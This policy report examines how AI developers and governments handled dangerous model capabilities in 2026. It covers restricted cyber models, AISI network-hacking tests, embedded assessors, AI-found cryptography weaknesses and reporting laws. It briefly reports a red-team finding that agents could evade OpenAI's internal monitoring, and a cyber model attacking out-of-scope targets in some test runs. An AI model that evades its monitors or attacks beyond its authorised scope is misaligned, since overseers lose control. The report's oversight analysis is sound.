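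While Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw to keep them from attackers, it publishes a hash of the finding, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the details haven't changed. But outsiders can't tell from a hash how serious a flaw is. Anthropic could safely publish more, such as the total number of flaws that partners have patched in their own software. Schneier's complaint still applied to patch rates in November, when most of the reported flaws had no known patch.

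### Wider access without the riskiest functions

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public. It did release Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that blocked cyber work attackers could also use, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which had more of its cyber skills available, to vetted partners. The split continues with the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

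The public got a safeguarded version, Fable 5, in June, between 56 and 84 days after Glasswing began. Anthropic was still working towards a general release on 2 June, and Fable 5 was already on sale when the Commerce Department restricted it later that month.

OpenAI also offered its cyber models to selected users. In April it opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers, and in May it gave defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, Neowin reported. In September it released GPT-6 Astra widely but limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of "alpha testers". The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune. Other users could ask Astra for defensive help such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central.

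On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it trained for authorised research into software flaws. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that the first users were approved customers in the part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme meant for simulated attacks. An early search of Firefox found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla has since fixed many of them. In a test with tempting targets outside the permitted area, GPT-6 Cyber attacked such a target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

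| Model and functions | First selected users | Wider access | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class model, most cyber work blocked | 7 April 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 | 56–84 |
| Mythos-class model, more cyber functions available | 7 April 2026 | 6 October 2026, for vetted applicants | 182 |
| GPT-6 Astra, exploit creation blocked | 3 September 2026 | From 4 September 2026 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | No general release | – |

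Astra reached its first subscribers only a day after its first customers, so the release schedule gave most defenders almost no head start. OpenAI was relying on safeguards to keep the dangerous functions from attackers, and Anthropic has done the same with Fable since June. If attackers get around these safeguards, defenders lose their head start, even if the stronger version stays restricted.

### Comparing warning time with patching time

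The warning time for Mythos Preview, or how long defenders had before attackers could gain the same capability, can reasonably start on 7 April, since Anthropic announced the model's abilities that day. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes this estimate. If the same lag applies to Mythos, attackers could have matched it between 7 October and 7 November:

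warning time = 183 to 214 days

The response time has two main parts. Suppose Anthropic reports a flaw on 7 April and the maintainer writes a patch in 14 days, the average Anthropic gave in May. Organisations then have to install it. The credit rating agency Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for others, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The longer figure fits better here, because defenders are trying to act before any attack:

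response time = 14 + 107 = 121 days

Defenders would then have 62 to 93 days to spare. But 107 days is a median, so about half the cases would still be unpatched on day 121. The margin also shrinks or disappears under other plausible assumptions.

| Assumption | Days available | Days needed | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 183–214 | 121 | 62 to 93 |
| Open-weight models trail by four to seven months | 122–214 | 121 | 1 to 93 |
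| Maintainer needs 90 days to write the patch | 183–214 | 197 | −14 to 17 |
| New partner finds and reports the flaw on 2 June | 127–158 | 121 | 6 to 37 |
| Maintainer gets the report on 8 September | 29–60 | 121 | −92 to −61 |

The shorter lag comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If that lag is right, attackers could have caught up as early as 7 August, leaving defenders one day to spare.

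Whether maintainers had enough time depends mostly on when Anthropic reported each flaw. To leave them 121 days, Anthropic had to report a flaw by 8 June for the 7 October date, or by 9 July for the later date of 7 November. In early September, the ledger listed only about 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had reported or maintainers had fixed, so more than half of the 5,087 reports probably reached maintainers after that, two to three months too late.

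The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so open-weight models might take longer than usual to match it. But attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model if they can steal a closed one or get round its safeguards. They might also find flaws that defenders haven't fixed.

The estimate looks plausible given a result Epoch AI reported on 29 October, 205 days after Glasswing began. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix shows where to look. Publishing a patch can therefore help attackers exploit the flaw before users install the update.

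Attackers often start exploiting a flaw within a week of its disclosure, according to Rapid7 security data covered in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). The 71% figure covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, and most of the flaws credited to Anthropic seem not to have been exploited so far. By 9 November, VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks on only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to the company.

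Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high or critical flaw, and 45 days for other flaws, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the 30-day limit is due to start in January 2027. The shorter deadline could speed up patching where maintainers have enough staff, but elsewhere attackers may read about a flaw before a patch exists.

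Some critics doubted early on that restricting the model was worthwhile. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that attackers would soon have similar abilities anyway. That is a strong reason not to rely on restriction for long, but a six-month delay is still useful to a company like Mozilla, which can patch its own product. It is much less useful to an organisation that has to wait for someone else's patch.

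### Who is left out

Anthropic chose partners whose software many others use, so a small water company or rural hospital was unlikely to qualify. These smaller organizations benefit when suppliers patch their products, but they still have to install the patches. They also couldn't count on expert help from CISA, which didn't have full access to Mythos until June. Moody's analysts expect smaller companies to become more worthwhile targets as AI makes attacks cheaper.

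In August, Anthropic began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Customers would receive results, such as suggested patches, but couldn't ask the model to write an attack. This could reach far more organisations than Glasswing, with less risk of misuse. But Anthropic described the work as early, and it began more than four months after the first partners got the model.

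On 8 October, Anthropic launched a programme to offer on-site engineers and its best models to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport. Anthropic (2026) conceded in the announcement that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The warning time for Mythos may have run out a day earlier, on 7 October, based on Epoch AI's shorter lag.

Glasswing brings volunteer maintainers more work than they can handle. Anthropic's new OSS Scanner lets them request free scans of their projects and sort through the results themselves. That gives them some control over the flow of reports, though Garrity objected that it also moves the checking from Anthropic to the volunteers. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers. Credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but a volunteer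 still needs time to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else.

Small organisations can take some precautions without access to the model or a patch for every flaw. In its May update, Anthropic recommended safer default settings, a second login step after the password, and detailed logs that help staff detect an intrusion. These steps also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. A hospital with no security staff may still need someone to carry them out.

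### Biology has no patch

A head start helps defenders much less in biology than in cybersecurity, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software. If selected scientists got early access to a model that could help make a dangerous virus, they might try to develop a vaccine, but they would first have to guess which virus an attacker would choose. With covid-19, scientists had the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, yet British and American regulators did not authorise a vaccine until December. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the six- or seven-month gap between closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity.

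Officials could use the time for measures that work against many pathogens, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or guarding laboratory stocks. They don't need access to the model to do this, and a clear public warning might be enough for them to start. Early access would be more useful to researchers testing whether a screening system catches the orders a model recommends.

Open-weight models limit the value of restricting access in biology too. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks that could have peaceful or harmful uses, and the model refused none of them.

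Anthropic already rations access to biology capabilities. Vetted life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2, while Fable's safeguards block or limit risky biology work for everyone else. A company can relax such limits in cybersecurity once enough users have installed the patches, but biology has no equivalent fix, so the developer has to keep the limits in place indefinitely. They lose much of their value once an open-weight model without safeguards has similar capabilities.

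## Government testing and private reports

Officials can learn about a dangerous capability without reading a system card. Government evaluators test some models themselves, a few outside groups now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies report some findings directly to security agencies. In 2026, developers privately told the US government that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. The NSA told the public months later, in a few sentences.

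### How government evaluators get access

AISI and CAISI, the British and American government evaluators, can test unreleased models mostly because developers let them. According to Kolt and colleagues, some developers promised the British government "early or priority access" in 2023. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release.

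A promise of early access leaves open how many days testers get. AISI got Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release, and it had not finished its experiments on GPT-6 Astra when that model's system card came out.

AISI's results can reach officials by several routes. OpenAI included some of the findings on Astra in its card, and AISI publishes others itself. As part of the British government, AISI can also share unpublished results with other officials, such as those at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security. CAISI published a detailed evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but its reported testing of Claude Mythos Preview became public through the press.

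The NSA also examines unreleased models in secret. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report by VandeHei (2026), the agency scrutinises them more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He named neither the models nor his sources, so readers can't tell whether he included the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted in June.

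### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra

AISI tests models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and take over. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small and weakly defended company network (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The April report came within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement of the model. It supported Anthropic's general warning, but a weakly defended network is a much easier target than the browsers and operating systems Anthropic had described. Anthropic had given no cyber rating for AISI to confirm, because its safety framework has no threshold for cybersecurity.

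AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a corporate network with stronger security controls. Unlike in a capture-the-flag exercise, AISI did not deliberately plant a way in.

On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI found that both successful models did original security research during the test, and that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

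The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a large company might have staff who notice an intruder within five hours. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The 23 successful runs all took place on the same network, so they show that the models could reliably beat that network, but not how many others they could beat.

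Even so, AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. This finding was useful because OpenAI's own experts and the security company Irregular had got different results on hardened targets, and AISI's test matched the wording of OpenAI's threshold more closely than most exercises do.

The confirmation came 89 days after the first customers got GPT-6 Astra. The delay was shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later in the autumn, but that model was also on sale before AISI reported the result. A minister could not have got this independent opinion from AISI's public work before the September release. AISI expects to test other developers' models but has not yet reported Zero Energy results for them, so an official can't tell whether the danger is limited to OpenAI's models.

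Once AISI had the result, the government passed it on quickly. By the next day, the NCSC was telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, The Next Web). A hospital manager could act on that advice without knowing what a cyber range is.

### Assessors inside the companies

Government evaluators usually see a model but may not see how the company stores it, monitors it or decides to release it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues argued that outside auditors should examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. They wanted auditors to interview staff, read governance records and change the scope of an audit if new problems came up.

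In the autumn, two companies moved in this direction. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. If an assessor agrees to a delay, anyone who relies on the public report has less time to respond to a dangerous capability.

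Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access better than their power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and its main power is to publish, or to leave and say why.

An earlier exercise suggests what such access can uncover. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. Testing a finished model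 from outside would probably not have revealed this. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

METR published its findings on 22 October, describing the system as it stood 93 days earlier. OpenAI needed some of that time to make repairs, and publishing the gaps earlier might have been dangerous. But a minister or legislator who waited for the public report did not learn of the problem until October.

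Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to a company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as models and software change. Assessors based at the company can notice such changes sooner than visiting assessors, but may find it harder to criticise staff they see every day.

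### Proposals for reporting to government

A developer can also report its findings directly to the government, as Anthropic did before it announced Mythos Preview. Two proposals from 2024 describe how such reports could become routine.

Kolt and colleagues would share details of current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power and data involved, only with the government, because much of this information is commercially sensitive. Officials could then prepare for a model before it had a system card. Independent experts and other developers would receive reports of accidents and near misses, as well as evidence of dangerous capabilities.

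Other developers would have to share their own findings to receive any. This requirement, which Kolt and colleagues call reciprocity, would give companies a reason to take part. Officials who received a report could ask for more details, order further tests or recommend changes to the rules. Independent experts would advise them on what to ask for.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system closer to the way security researchers report software flaws. Whoever finds a worrying capability would tell a coordinator, which would check whether the report is important and pass it to the bodies that can defend against the danger. Some reports could be compulsory and others voluntary. The aim is to give the defenders as much time as possible.

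If a developer finds that its model can design a toxin that existing tests miss, the coordinator in O'Brien and colleagues' plan might alert health officials and the companies that make the tests. Under Kolt and colleagues' plan, rival developers would also learn of the finding and could check their own models. This second plan makes it less likely that one slow or reluctant office will delay the warning, but more people could leak the finding.

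### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Much of today's cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. Large quantum computers could one day solve some of them, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Replacing the old methods takes years, partly because manufacturers build them into devices that are hard to update.

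During 2026, AI developers found that older cryptographic methods might weaken sooner than expected. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government, but they did not name the affected methods, publish their techniques or give exact dates.

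VandeHei described the private reports somewhat differently. He said Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The two accounts can both be true, since a weakness may reduce the computing power an attack needs but still leave it needing a great deal.

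The NSA then asked the companies to stop this work. Anthropic has been "in a holding pattern" since October, and Google nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, via Geo News, 2026). If the NSA's request prompted Anthropic's pause, the agency knew of the problem at least 32 days before it told the public, and probably several months before.

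The public events that followed were confusing. The table draws mainly on the chronology in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) and on the Reuters story.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography; The Information reports a pause in OpenAI's research |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster switch to post-quantum standards; three agencies say there is no immediate and widespread threat; eight technology companies back the switch |
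| 3 December | Britain confirms a new discovery; the Financial Times links it to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm their role |
| 6 December | Axios and Reuters describe the private reports and the NSA's plans to restrict research |

### Two statements on the same day

In its notice of 2 December, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some methods in current use. It said these discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information.

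The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) present the two statements together in *Feds*, written for the cybersecurity news site The Record. Someone who saw only one statement could have been alarmed or reassured, depending on which one they saw.

The statements are compatible because a distant threat can require immediate work if the repair takes long enough. An order that President Trump signed in June gave agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems, depending on the type of cryptography, and until 2035 to finish. If attackers could exploit the weaknesses in 2029, an agency that met its 2030 deadline would still be too late. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A delay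 of even a few months can therefore matter for information that must stay secret for 20 years.

The documents also had different audiences, with the NSA writing mainly to the operators and suppliers of military and classified networks and the joint statement meant for everyone. But both were public, and neither helped a bank or a water company work out how worried it should be. A sentence explaining why operators should hurry despite the lack of an immediate threat would have prevented some of the confusion.

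In a paper of 30 November, Anthropic described a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in those standards. Two days later the NSA told operators to adopt them quickly. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agency was referring to Anthropic's paper.

Britain was the first to clear this up. On 3 December the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the new discovery concerned other methods, which are in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate threat. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He also said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum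 protection.

### Markets and the joint statement

The NSA's guidance told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that cryptocurrencies rely on, but it did not say that anyone had broken them. Bitcoin owners had to guess whether the agency was repeating old policy or hinting at what the AI models had found. Investors could not wait for clarification. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, Caputo and colleagues reported.

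Rumours filled some of the gaps, including one that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Later the cryptocurrency site Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the discoveries did not break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. If that is right, the public learned something more useful from an anonymous source than from the official notices.

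The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to restore calm. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that nobody needed to hoard food. The White House promoted the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who reminded the companies of their commitments in the White House Accord. The companies acknowledged consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement therefore confirms who made the discoveries but is not an independent check on the government's account of the danger.

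The companies' own plans may be more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. They know what their models found, so other companies might reasonably treat this as a sign to hurry. But AI companies are also unusually attractive targets for spies and have the engineers to switch quickly. The NCSC, which also knew of the discovery, kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important British systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional.

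### Who heard, and from whom

The private reports gave the NSA time to prepare. When it published the warning, it also published instructions to list the systems that use old methods, decide which matter most, and require new equipment to support the approved replacements. System cards seldom give operators guidance this practical.

Everyone else depended on what the NSA chose to relay. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse directed questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office then publicly agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A government without such close ties may have had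 only the public notice to rely on.

Even the Five Eyes tell the public little. In June, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warned that AI would transform cyber risk within months rather than years. It came out around the time the private talks on encryption began, but it was too general for an operator to know from it to look at cryptography.

It isn't clear what legislators knew. Neither the NSA's notice nor the companies' joint statement mentions a briefing for Congress, though members of the intelligence committees may have received one in secret. Other members had only the few sentences that the public had. They could hardly question the NSA's handling of the matter, or decide whether agencies needed more money to switch sooner, without knowing how serious the weaknesses were.

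### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for withholding the details is that nobody can fix the problem quickly, so publishing a method now could give attackers years to use it. Researchers often wait to publish an ordinary software flaw until a patch exists, but fixing this problem means replacing cryptography in a vast number of systems, and some devices may need new hardware.

Even naming the affected method might help other researchers by showing them where to point their own AI models. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work from the companies, which largely police their own security. He called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". Geo News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thinks the government is right to decide who sees such research and when.

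Operators can take some useful steps without the details. On 3 December the NCSC published advice on "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another without rebuilding the system. An organisation that can do this easily is better protected whichever method fails. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, called agility the real measure of readiness.

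### The case against

Secrecy makes it harder to decide what to fix first. A bank with thousands of systems can't replace them all at once, so it would want to start with those that use the weakened method. If it doesn't know which method that is, it may spend months on systems that are in no particular danger. Outsiders also can't check whether the weaknesses are as serious as officials suggest, or more serious.

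The NSA is an awkward source to depend on for this information because it both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, so an unpublished weakness can be valuable to it. In this case it issued a public warning sooner than even the companies expected, which is good evidence that it did not simply keep the discovery for its own use. It might withhold a discovery in another case, and the public would have no way of knowing.

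Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agency is now considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant finding and require security clearances for sensitive work. It may also want companies to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI say they already do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

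Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources noted that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a pause of that length uses up more than half of the American lead.

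The companies make a related argument in their joint statement. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. If the attempts stop, the weaknesses remain, and defenders may learn of the next one from an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in continuing their research, but independent cryptographers, including the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, have also warned that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries.

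The government could be more open about the attack's existence without publishing the attack itself. Before releasing its lattice paper, Anthropic showed the results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the government. A similar group could examine the secret findings and tell the public how serious they are and how soon operators need to act, without describing the method. Congress could receive the full account in a closed hearing. The clearance rules would make the outside review harder to arrange, since many leading cryptographers are not American and some already fear losing access to their own work.

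## What companies must report, and what they have promised

The companies that found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026 told the US government before they told the public, although no federal AI law required them to. California and the European Union have laws that require some reports, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mainly cover new releases and serious incidents. None of them sets a fixed deadline that starts when a company discovers a dangerous capability in a model it hasn't released.

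### Which rules are in force

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. In the EU, the duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them by demanding information, accessing models or recalling them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Illinois has also passed SB 315, which defines a reportable incident in the same words as California's and New York's laws.

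Trump signed an executive order in late 2025 that aimed to limit state regulation of AI, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress had not passed a bill to override state AI laws when it left for the midterm campaign. As of 18 November, California's governor was proposing to strengthen SB 53.

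Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers "frontier models", meaning models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

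A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it makes a new or substantially modified model available to outsiders. Large developers must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement. If the law had applied in 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have broken the law by publishing the model's card 22 days after the public got access to the model. Calling the model "experimental" would probably not have changed this.

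The reporting requirement has an exception for outsiders who get a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Some customers were trying Claude Mythos Preview at least 12 days before Anthropic published its system card. The card was due earlier if those customers were mainly using the model for their own work rather than evaluating it.

Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule and tell Cal OES in writing.

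Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A break-in might therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed the model, however much the model helped.

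Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state attorney general can sue. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, so a voluntary promise in the framework becomes enforceable. The company can still rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

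### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The law firm Davis Polk says the amendments bring the act closer to California's.

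The biggest difference is that a developer must notify the state within 72 hours of identifying an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act. The office can also make detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so some of the reporting requirements may change.

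As in California, companies can redact what they publish for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final act lowered the fines originally proposed and dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

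The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. Regulators presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025.

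The rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement and the chapter are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies their decision to release a model. The report must include all the test results needed to understand the risks, an account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues graded in 2025 included a sample question, so the AI Office should get evidence that the public lacked.

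The report must also cover changes that could make safeguards less effective. The Code's example is written reasoning that is harder for people to read, which is close to what OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. Companies must also describe how their next models may differ from current ones. In their safety frameworks, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far.

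The Model Report is due by the day the model goes on the market. If a company acts in good faith and promptly provides an interim report, the AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late. For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report at least every six months.

Incident deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm that the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
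|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

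The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. If the United States adopts the clearance rules that the NSA is considering for cryptography research, an American company might have to withhold such findings from European regulators under that exception. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules for these models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

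### How these reports differ from system cards

A system card is addressed to nobody in particular, but most of the other reports go to a named authority, which can ask questions and compare companies.

| Document | Recipient | When it is due | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card used to comply with SB 53 | Everyone | By release to outsiders | The card, with any redactions |
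| California summary of internal risk | Cal OES | Normally every three months | Nothing |
| California incident report | Cal OES | 15 days | Anonymised totals, once a year |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | By release on the EU market | A summary, where necessary |
| EU incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | No automatic publication |

California's summaries could reveal a danger before any system card exists, but they are due only every three months. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for only 42 days when the company published its card, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived later. The duty also applies only if a company has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such rules can encourage companies to assess less unless the law sets minimum requirements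 for assessments.

The summaries may also never leave Cal OES. SB 53 explicitly allows the state to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Bank regulators, for example, might never see a summary showing that an unreleased model could break into banks' computer systems.

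The AI Office has a more direct role, but it needs enough experts to understand what it receives. When the Code came out, the experts who had led its drafting wrote that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and setting up a team to look ahead.

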